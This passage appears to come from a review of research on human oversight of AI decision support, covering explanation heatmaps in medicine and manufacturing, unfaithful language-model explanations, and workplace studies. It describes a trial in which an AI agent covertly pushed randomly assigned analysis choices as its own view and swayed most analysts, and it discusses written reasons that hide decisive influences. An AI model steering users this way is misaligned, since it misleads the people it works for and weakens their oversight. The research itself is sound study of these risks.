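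Whether the radiologists improved on the AI therefore depends on how much worse a missed lesion is than a false alarm. The AI classified 90% of the X-rays correctly, and radiologists with heatmaps classified 79% correctly. The radiologists scored slightly higher on balanced accuracy because, with 43 clear X-rays and seven lesions, this measure counts a missed lesion as about six times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that considers a missed lesion even worse than that would rate the radiologists further ahead of the AI.

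One likely reason for the difference between the two experiments is that the advice about circuit boards was easier to verify. Faultless boards of one type look alike, so a factory worker can compare the marked spot with the reference photograph and see whether a component is missing. Healthy chests vary, and a faint shadow may still be ambiguous after a radiologist has studied it.

### The AI's grounds, or a place to look

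The two heatmaps also came from different methods. The factory software learned only from photographs of faultless boards. Its score measures how much a new board as a whole differs from them, and its heatmap shows how much each part differs. The X-ray heatmap marks the areas that most influenced a neural network's estimate that a lesion was present.

Senoner and colleagues say that the heatmap adds no information from the AI's perspective, because both groups saw identical scores. But it does tell the worker where a suspected defect is, which would be useful even to someone with no interest in where the score came from. Suppose a speck of dust lowers a faultless board's score to 85. A worker with the heatmap can look at the marked spot and see the dust, while a worker with only the score has to search the whole board for a defect that isn't there, and may reject the board to be safe. The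 heatmap might also show a small defect as a bright spot when the rest of the board is so normal that the total score stays above 90.

The X-ray heatmap is less useful for finding errors. If the network misses a lesion, the map probably won't mark it, and a radiologist who searches only the marked areas may miss it too. If the network raises a false alarm, the map draws attention to a patch of lung where a lesion may be hard to rule out.

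The heatmap at Siemens showed both the basis for the AI's judgment and where to look, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them helped. A study of chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. They gave doctors correct advice with or without markings on the image, though Senoner and colleagues point out that the markings were expert annotations standing in for an AI's explanation. According to Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, doctors who were not specialists in the task could benefit from these explanations, while specialists did not improve significantly.

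No model produced the markings, so the doctors who benefited from them can't have done so by understanding how a model reached its answer. Being shown the right place to look was enough. This weakens the claim that operators need to know the AI's reasons, but not the claim that they need more than its answer alone. Because all the advice was correct, the experiment doesn't show whether the markings would have helped anyone reject wrong advice.

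### Clinicians with a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave AI models with a deliberate fault to hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

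Each clinician diagnosed two patients unaided and six with the help of an AI model, which was systematically biased for three of the six. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanation was a heatmap over the X-ray that made the bias visible. According to Michigan Engineering, it highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age.

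Without AI help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added to or took from this figure, according to Healthcare Dive and MDedge.

| | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and heatmap | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, and this difference was not statistically significant. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Bad advice lowered accuracy far more than good advice raised it. If a model behaved like the standard one for four patients in five and like the biased one for the fifth, clinicians who saw its predictions without heatmaps would be about as accurate as they were with no model.

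The argument that operators must understand the AI is most plausible for systematic, confident errors like the asthma rule, so this experiment is an important test of it. Jabbour and colleagues built a model with such an error and showed clinicians a picture of the error, but many still followed the model.

A defender of the argument could reply that the picture was not comprehensible. Jabbour makes a similar point in a University of Michigan account, saying that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating". When the model is judging by age, the clinician may see a bright patch over a bone. The clinician then has to know what the colours mean, notice that the bone is irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction is worthless. The doctors who found the asthma rule could read it as a sentence, and they had time to discuss it.

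This reply is reasonable, but it means admitting that a heatmap, which Nicolson and colleagues call the most common type of explanation in medical imaging, may not give clinicians the understanding the argument depends on. The written sentence "This prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better. Also, the participants were general hospital clinicians, and radiologists might have noticed sooner when a heatmap highlighted areas outside the lungs.

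The standard model's heatmaps added only 1.5 points to the benefit of its predictions. Senoner and colleagues suggest that this figure may have been reduced because the clinicians also saw biased explanations, which lowered their trust. That is possible, but clinicians at work can't be sure that every explanation they see is sound.

### Small average benefits and large individual differences

In other experiments with clinicians, most of the benefit also comes from the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. If every surgeon read every scan under each condition, the explanation added about seven correct readings out of 875.

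Dermatologists benefited somewhat more in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025). The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with an added explanation, a statistically significant improvement. But only 34 did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Some of this variation is bound to be chance, because anyone's score on a limited set of images will vary a little between rounds.

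Nicolson and colleagues looked more closely at such differences by asking nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate from ultrasound images how far a pregnancy had advanced. Each judged 65 images alone, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one they have seen at 30 weeks.

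The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when participants saw the model's estimates, and then to 14.3 when they also saw explanations. The second improvement was not significant, and practice could account for some of it because everyone saw the explanations last. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. The participants hadn't been trained to judge age by eye, since clinicians normally take measurements.

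Participants reacted very differently to the explanations, which the averages don't show. One participant agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time, with or without explanations. Some participants found the explanations "very confusing", while others found them helpful.

Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their age, experience and opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. Afterwards, though, the participants who said the explanations had helped were generally the ones whose estimates had improved. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments on meals, in which people preferred the explanations that were worse at revealing errors. Both findings may hold, because a clinician could judge fairly well whether one explanation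 helped and still be poor at judging which of two would help more. There were only ten participants, so the correlation could easily look different in a larger group.

Explanations also made the participants slightly more confident in their estimates, although the estimates had not clearly improved. Trust in the model did not rise and, if anything, fell. By the end of the study, the participants were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model in their own practice.

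The average result of a published experiment is therefore a poor guide for employers to how explanations will affect a particular operator. A clinic could instead test each clinician on cases with known answers, half with explanations and half without, in random order. Each clinician would need to do a fairly large number of cases for the clinic to tell real differences from chance. The clinic could then let clinicians who do worse with explanations turn them off.

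Reviews of the medical research also find mixed results. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations from imaging AI. They excluded another 90 papers, mainly because no health professional had evaluated the explanations. In several of the 51 studies, explanations that used examples or medical concepts were associated with better decisions. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, and their effects on decisions were less clear. This is only a tendency across studies with different tasks, and Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile".

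*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a broader review, counted 87 studies that compared people working alone with people using an AI, of which 76 reported positive results. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of explanations. The review found both good and bad effects from explanations and displays of uncertainty.

### What expertise changes

Senoner and colleagues also gave the circuit-board task to people recruited online, which lets us compare experts and laypeople on the same images. Laypeople had a balanced accuracy of 72.4% without any AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the heatmap. The heatmap's benefit over the score, 6.3 points when calculated before rounding, was almost as large as the factory workers' 7.7. Laypeople overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong answers when they had the heatmap, compared with 65.8% when they had the score.

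So people don't need factory experience to benefit from a heatmap, at least when they can compare the marked spot with a photograph of a faultless board. This is further evidence that the heatmap helped partly by showing people where to look. But the laypeople with heatmaps still did much worse than the AI alone, which reached 95.6%. Their ratio of rightful to wrongful overrulings (*d*/*f*) was about 16, and it must be above 39 to improve the decisions of an AI that is right 97.5% of the time. The factory workers with heatmaps had a ratio of 69, and they were the only one of the four groups using the AI whose oversight improved its decisions.

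The comparison is imperfect because the online participants worked for a small fee and a bonus, and only half of those who started ended up in the analysis. Still, the results suggest that expertise matters most for what the operator does after looking at the marked spot. A layperson can see that a component differs from the one in the photograph, but a worker is more likely to know whether the difference matters.

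The specialists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment did not improve significantly with markings, which seems to contradict this. They may have had less room to improve, since a radiologist who has already found the abnormality gains little from an arrow pointing to it. The radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment did benefit, but by raising fewer false alarms rather than finding more lesions. Explanations may therefore help novices find problems and experts rule them out. The two experiments are too different to establish this, but a hospital could test it by reporting missed lesions and false alarms separately for junior and senior staff.

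Experts may also object to explanations that novices like. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested two displays on 11 experienced controllers, most of them now instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. Software searched for a way to keep aircraft on conflicting routes apart. One display showed only the proposed routes and the instructions to give the pilots. The other was a heatmap of the alternatives the software had explored, with safe changes of course in green and dangerous ones in red. It let a controller check, for example, whether an aircraft could turn left when the software proposed a right turn. This display is closer to Miller's idea of showing evidence for several options than to an ordinary heatmap.

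Recordings of brain activity indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap for both groups, and participants reported in questionnaires that they were more willing to use it. But in interviews, the experts favoured the plain display and worried that the heatmap would clutter the screen and hide critical information. Participants generally considered the heatmap more suitable for training and planning than for live traffic. This fits the European aviation regulator's advice to match the detail and timing of an explanation to the urgency of the task.

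The results don't include how often controllers accepted a good solution or rejected a bad one, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmap improved oversight. Without those rates, the lower workload could mean either that the heatmap made the proposal easier to check or that controllers checked it less.

### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations are the wrong safeguard for medical AI. They recommended "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues) as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Internal validation tests a model on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. Their position resembles London's defence of proven reliability but rests more on doubts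 about whether explanations work.

Jabbour and colleagues' results support testing a model rather than relying on explanations of its output. Testing the biased model on patients over 80 without pneumonia would have revealed the fault immediately, whereas the heatmaps barely helped the clinicians who saw them. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research showing that many heatmap methods produce pictures that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. A hospital that can afford only a thorough test of the model or an explanation on every screen should choose the test.

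In the factory experiment, Senoner and colleagues knew how accurate their AI was, but workers could not have used that figure to identify which of the 200 scores were wrong. The heatmap helped them find almost all of the wrong scores. Validation and explanation therefore serve different purposes, and the objection is much stronger against using explanations as a substitute for testing than against using them as an aid to inspection.

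External validation would not have exposed the asthma rule at any hospital that also sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, so there is still a good case for explaining a model to the people who approve it.

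## AI systems that give their reasons in plain language

A sentence about the patient's age might have warned clinicians about the X-ray model's bias better than a heatmap did. Language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can write such sentences about almost any answer and respond to the operator's follow-up questions. If operators miss errors mainly because explanations are hard to understand, language models should help a great deal.

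### Why a written reason may not be the cause

Suppose the engineer asks a language model why the pump is vibrating. The model has the sensor readings and the service log, where someone on the night shift has written "bearing again?". It answers that the bearing is worn and clearly explains this using vibration and temperature, but doesn't mention the note. The explanation may be entirely true, yet the model might have diagnosed a faulty sensor if the note hadn't been there.

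One reason this can happen is the order in which the model generates its text. If the answer comes first, the model writes the explanation as a continuation of it, so the explanation will probably support the bearing diagnosis whatever led to that diagnosis. Many models write out steps before they answer, and these can affect the answer because the model generates it from them. But the remark in the log can bias both the steps and the answer towards the bearing diagnosis without appearing in either.

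*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" to mean supporting details about why an answer is correct, without assuming that these details describe how the model arrived at it. The paper suggests that language models give so many supporting details without being asked because people prefer longer answers and developers often train models on people's preferences. Like training on human-written explanations, this rewards convincing text whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer.

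A plant could test how often its own system leaves a decisive influence out of its written reasons. It would record the model's diagnosis of 200 past faults, then add a hint to each case, such as "The shift manager suspects the sensor", and ask again. Suppose the diagnosis changes to a faulty sensor in 60 cases, but the written reasons mention the manager in only 15 of them. In the other 45, an engineer would read an argument about the readings and not learn that the manager's guess had probably changed the diagnosis.

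Some of the 60 changes could be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If asking again without the hint also changes 10 diagnoses to the sensor, about 10 of the 60 changes probably had nothing to do with the manager. The test also covers only influences that someone thinks to plant. Before the pneumonia team read the asthma rule, they had no reason to test whether a history of asthma made patients look safer.

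Fok and Weld point out that an unfaithful reason does little harm if the engineer can check the bearing. It matters more when the engineer has nothing to check, as when a question has several defensible answers.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that when an expert hands work to an AI agent, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, but the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (October 2026), reported a randomised trial of this assumption. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, an Anthropic product that writes and runs programs on a user's instructions.

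The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a voluntary advisory service. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a measure. They then had to make three more technical decisions, each with two defensible options. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold.

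For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to present that option as its own view and give the strongest arguments the data supported. They also told it not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change position if the data clearly contradicted that view.

The agent's explanations were therefore honest about the data but unfaithful. A coin flip had determined which measure of productivity it favoured, but it argued for that measure on its merits. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance. Because the researchers instructed the agent to take that position, the trial doesn't show how often a language model leaves out the real cause of its answer without such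 instructions.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the technical decisions. The table shows the rate for each.

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | The same for all, or according to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
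| Farms to include | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

Coin flips would match the analysts' own preferences half the time, so 86% overstates the agent's influence. If the agent settled a share *s* of the decisions and the analysts made the rest without regard to it, they would end up with its option in

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

of all decisions. For this to equal 86%, *s* has to be 72%. This is also the effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, with a 95% interval from 60 to 83.

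In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

In 38 cases, analysts stated a preference before the agent made a recommendation. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the recommendation differed from their preference and 6% of the time when it matched. One analyst studied the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then gave reasons against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation with a one-line reply.

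None of this is overreliance in the usual sense, because neither option was wrong. An analyst who finds both measures of productivity acceptable might reasonably take whichever the agent proposes and spend the effort on something else. But the cooperative's board would wrongly think it was getting the analyst's judgement. The analysts knew much more about statistics than about farming, so they may have had weaker views on crop yields than an agricultural economist would.

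IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese press account, reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, and that trust in AI made no reliable difference. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced ones.

### The final recommendation

A fifth coin flip determined whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it, and this had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. The effect in the planned analysis was 17 percentage points and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069).

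By that stage, the analysts' estimate was either above or below the board's threshold, so there was less left to argue about. The agent had already influenced that estimate. In an additional analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would probably miss that influence, because the code and calculations could all be correct.

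Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan of analysis publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the best result, and late registration gives weaker protection. This seems unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points. It gives more reason for caution about the effect on the final recommendation, where a small change in the analysis could decide whether the result is statistically significant. The researchers didn't plan the analysis behind the 82% figure in advance, so that finding needs repeating.

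The trial also can't show that the agent's reasons persuaded anyone. It compared agents that favoured different options, and every agent argued for its option, so no group received a preference without arguments. The analysts might have agreed just as often if the agent had only written "I'd use yield per hectare", especially since it was also writing the code and agreeing was less work than redirecting it.

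### Borrowed reasons

Afterwards, without access to their conversation with the agent, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the alternative. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four technical decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had resisted at least once (average ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100).

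The 77% is weaker evidence of borrowing than it looks, because there are few good arguments for measuring yield per hectare, and an analyst who had never used the agent might have given the same ones. The near-verbatim repetitions are better evidence. The 15% may also have an innocent explanation, since people asked why they chose an option normally describe its merits and not who suggested it.

Still, people can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices influenced the agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

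This is a problem for any employer that asks operators to write down their reasons as evidence of oversight. A benefits official who copies the software's grounds for refusing a claim into the file may sincerely believe them, and an auditor reading the file would see a well-reasoned human decision. The employer could detect some copying by comparing the official's text with the software's. It could also show some officials the opposite recommendation on old or invented cases, as the coin flips did, to find out how much the recommendation affects their decisions.

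The borrowed judgements may also be the same across organisations. When the researchers ran an agent without any assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten organisations each had an analyst use that agent on this problem, the reports might agree because the analysts used the same software, and a reader could mistake this for ten independent confirmations.

Analysts might not do better without the agent. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Six of them (55%) made serious errors in their methods or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. The 11 also took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. Because they chose not to use AI, they may have differed from the others in other ways, but the difference in errors is large.

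### Questions with right answers

Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of written reasons in an experiment with 308 people. They asked participants difficult factual questions and showed them answers attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. They had prepared the answers in advance with two commercial systems, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, so they could control what each answer contained. Half of the answers were correct. Each participant saw correct and incorrect answers with and without supporting details, and with and without clickable sources.

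Supporting details in plain language made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong, as highlighted words had often done in earlier experiments. The details therefore made its answers more persuasive without making errors easier to spot. Adding either details or sources also made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than the supporting details did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Operators need this kind of help to improve on an accurate AI. Sources make answers easier to verify, and people can benefit from them without learning how the model works.

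Some explanations contradicted themselves, for instance by giving two figures that could not both be true. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. A contradiction is one of the few errors a reader can find without knowing the subject. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that had arisen naturally, so those three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

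A fluent explanation of a wrong answer is riskier than a clumsy one because it gives the reader fewer reasons to doubt the answer. If developers trained a model to remove contradictions from its text without making its answers more accurate, they would remove one of the few signs that helped readers notice errors.

### Engineers who used AI to learn

Over months, an operator has to retain enough knowledge of the work to judge an AI system's advice. Anthropic tested whether AI help interferes with retaining that knowledge in a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior.

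The engineers had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a programming library they didn't know. One group had an AI assistant that could read their code and write the correct solution on request, while the other group worked without AI. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, and nobody could use AI for it.

Engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster, but this could have been chance. One likely reason for the gap in scores is that engineers without AI made more mistakes with Trio and had to work out the causes themselves.

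The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the engineers who had AI by how they used it.

| Use of the AI | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
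| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as those without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. All 24 could have asked the assistant to explain anything it wrote, but the high scorers were those who asked for explanations, or asked about the underlying concepts, and then used what they read.

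These groups are very small, and the engineers chose how to work. Those who asked about concepts may have already been more curious or more capable, and Anthropic says the patterns don't establish a cause. A trial could test for one by randomly assigning some engineers to ask about each piece of generated code before using it. The quiz also came right after the task, so it didn't measure whether the gap lasts.

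The trial measured how well participants understood the code, not the model that produced it. Understanding the code is probably more useful to an engineer who has to approve an AI's work, since the engineer can read and run the code. A plant that introduced a language model to diagnose pumps would likewise have reason to worry that new engineers might never learn to diagnose pumps themselves.

### Remedies researchers have tried

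Showing sources has the best support so far. It reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment with Theta and helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. But a link helps only if the source is relevant and the operator opens it. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources, and another experiment in which people rarely clicked the links. For the pump, a system could display the relevant lines of the service log and the temperature curve next to its diagnosis, so the engineer wouldn't have to look for them.

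Another approach is to show people two systems' answers so they can see where the systems disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On the questions that tested this, each team gave its own answer, saw two AI systems' answers with their confidence and reasons, and then decided together.

One question was to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The first system reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The second answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can confirm that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team had already said nitrogen and kept its answer. Trusting the higher confidence score would have led it to choose carbon. Across the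 tournaments, the scores were almost useless for deciding who was right when people and AI disagreed.

The teams did better with AI than either the people or the AI did alone, and their share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% across the bonus rounds. But a second system can make matters worse when it makes the same mistake as the operator. When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time. Highly skilled teams were especially prone to this. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment with car prices, seeing a conflict made no difference. Showing disagreement seems to help mainly when the operator can work out which side is right.

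Teams also abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues didn't assign explanations at random, though, so the systems that cited clues may have been better. Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, but coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. A developer who added quotations to every explanation might therefore gain players' trust without helping them find errors.

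Operators can also commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is one of the forms of cognitive forcing that recovered some accuracy in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals. The trivia tournaments don't add to this evidence because every team answered first, so there was no comparison group.

The analysts' trial suggests that committing to a view first gives limited protection against an agent that argues well. Among analysts who spoke first, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them and 94% kept their view when it agreed. If the agent had agreed with half of them, they would have ended up with its option about 77% of the time. That is lower than the 86% for all decisions, but still far above the 50% expected if none had changed their minds. These analysts had also volunteered their views, so they were probably surer of them than people who are required to enter one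 before continuing.

Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view first, but they tested neither. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) suggests standing instructions that make the agent point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The closest test of arguing for every option is Le and colleagues' experiment with house prices, where people avoided more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

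## AI decision support observed in workplaces

People who use an AI system at work have often seen hundreds of its answers, know which colleagues trust it, and have other cases waiting. Experiments leave out most of these conditions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research on oversight consists largely of theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, and no longer reflects practice.

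Researchers study AI decision support in workplaces by watching operators for months, interviewing them, or analysing records of their decisions. They can see how long operators spend on a case, whom they ask when unsure, and who has the authority to overrule the system. Causes are much harder to establish, because researchers cannot repeat the same shift with a different tool, and departments that use different tools usually differ in many other ways too.

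### Time and the means to check

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) report on a ten-month study of 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Starting in January 2019, they observed the radiologists at work for more than 500 hours and conducted 33 interviews. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons. The radiologists formed their own opinion before opening the AI's result, which differed from theirs in most cases.

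| Diagnosis | What radiologists could check the result against | What they usually did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | A CT scan with hundreds of adjustable images, and earlier scans | Investigated it and often changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, earlier images and health records, in under three minutes per patient | Glanced at it and dismissed it |
| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a textbook of standard images | Looked again and kept their own answer |

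When the lung tool marked a spot, radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images and changed the contrast to see whether it was a growth or a blood vessel. In one case the tool marked three spots that the radiologist had not flagged, and the radiologist accepted two and rejected one. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking an "AI interrogation practice". It let radiologists verify the tool's advice against the scan, although they learned nothing from it about how the model worked.

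The breast radiologists could also have examined the marked areas more closely, but they each saw over 100 patients a day, and the tool often marked tissue they had already judged harmless. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said. The bone-age radiologists, by contrast, had nothing new to look at when they disagreed with the AI. It gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", while their textbook showed a typical hand for each year of age.

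An explanation might have helped the radiologists assessing bone age. They wondered whether the AI was judging by the wrist, which some of them considered less reliable than the fingers, and a heatmap could have suggested an answer. The underlying software could produce one, but the hospital hadn't implemented it. A heatmap would have given the breast radiologists one more thing to look at in three minutes. Lebovitz and colleagues think explanations may make professionals better able to engage with an AI's result without necessarily making them more willing to do so.

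The hospital's head of AI research thought explanations were unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. The bone-age department is a counterexample. Its radiologists rarely used their tool's answers, even though the department had been eager to try it and, in published tests, it had agreed with radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. London's argument that reliability can justify using an opaque system may be sound, but a good test record didn't persuade these radiologists to rely on one.

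Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't determine whether ignoring the AI harmed anyone, because they had no full record of what later happened to patients. The breast radiologists may have been right to dismiss most of the AI's marks. Three departments are also too few to establish why only the lung radiologists developed a way to question the AI. They had richer images and a tool they found useful, and either could be the reason.

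### People between the model and the decision

In some organisations, one person interprets the AI's output and another acts on it. In *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman report that introducing crime prediction in the Dutch police led to a new occupation, the "intelligence officer". *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* describes 31 months of fieldwork with these officers, who had to translate a learning algorithm's predictions for police managers.

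The officers began as messengers who passed on the predictions. Managers needed to know what the predictions meant, so the officers became interpreters. But they could not see how the algorithm had reached its results, and had to rely on their own knowledge of crime to make sense of them. Eventually they became curators who chose what managers saw and substituted their own judgement for the algorithm's.

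The managers received advice they could understand, but an officer's explanation of a burglary forecast could misrepresent how the algorithm produced it, just as the generated text about bearing wear could misrepresent the system it described. The officers may have improved the forecasts, since they had information the algorithm lacked, but the fieldwork wasn't designed to test this. To test it, the police would have had to record both the original forecasts and the officers' versions, then compare them with later crimes. Even then, a correct forecast might have looked wrong because a patrol prevented the burglary.

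Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system, in its emergency department in late 2018. The system estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitor the scores and phone the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. Mark Sendak, Madeleine Clare Elish and colleagues, who developed and evaluated the system, described it in a 2020 case study. They worked with clinicians to define the problem, trained staff, left treatment decisions to the doctors and kept collecting feedback, rather than relying on explaining the model.

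Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins later described how this required the nurses to read the patient's record, choose a good moment to call and be tactful with doctors who outranked them. A doctor who doubted a score could discuss the patient with an experienced nurse, which may have been more useful than a list of the model's inputs.

Clinicians at Duke accepted Sepsis Watch, a black-box model, without an explanation of each prediction. Duke had no comparison group that received explanations, so the deployment doesn't show whether they would have helped. Clinicians may also accept a model without catching its errors. A nurse who presents every alert persuasively could increase overreliance, just as a persuasive written explanation can.

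In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use an AI, its developers and the people it affects, including relationships between the professionals themselves. She is concerned that an AI's apparent certainty may discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. A hospital or factory could easily miss this if it records only whether professionals agree with the AI.

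### Errors caught without an explanation

The best evidence that operators can catch an AI's errors at work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, a tool there has helped child-welfare call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. It uses public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the department that runs the service, workers always have discretion over how they use the score. But during the period researchers studied, workers needed a supervisor's approval if they decided not to investigate some of the highest-risk cases, which the tool labelled "mandatory".

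For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, such as by recording a family's past contacts with public services as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the scores workers should have seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

Workers used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. After its introduction, they still investigated about 45% of reports overall, but among reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake.

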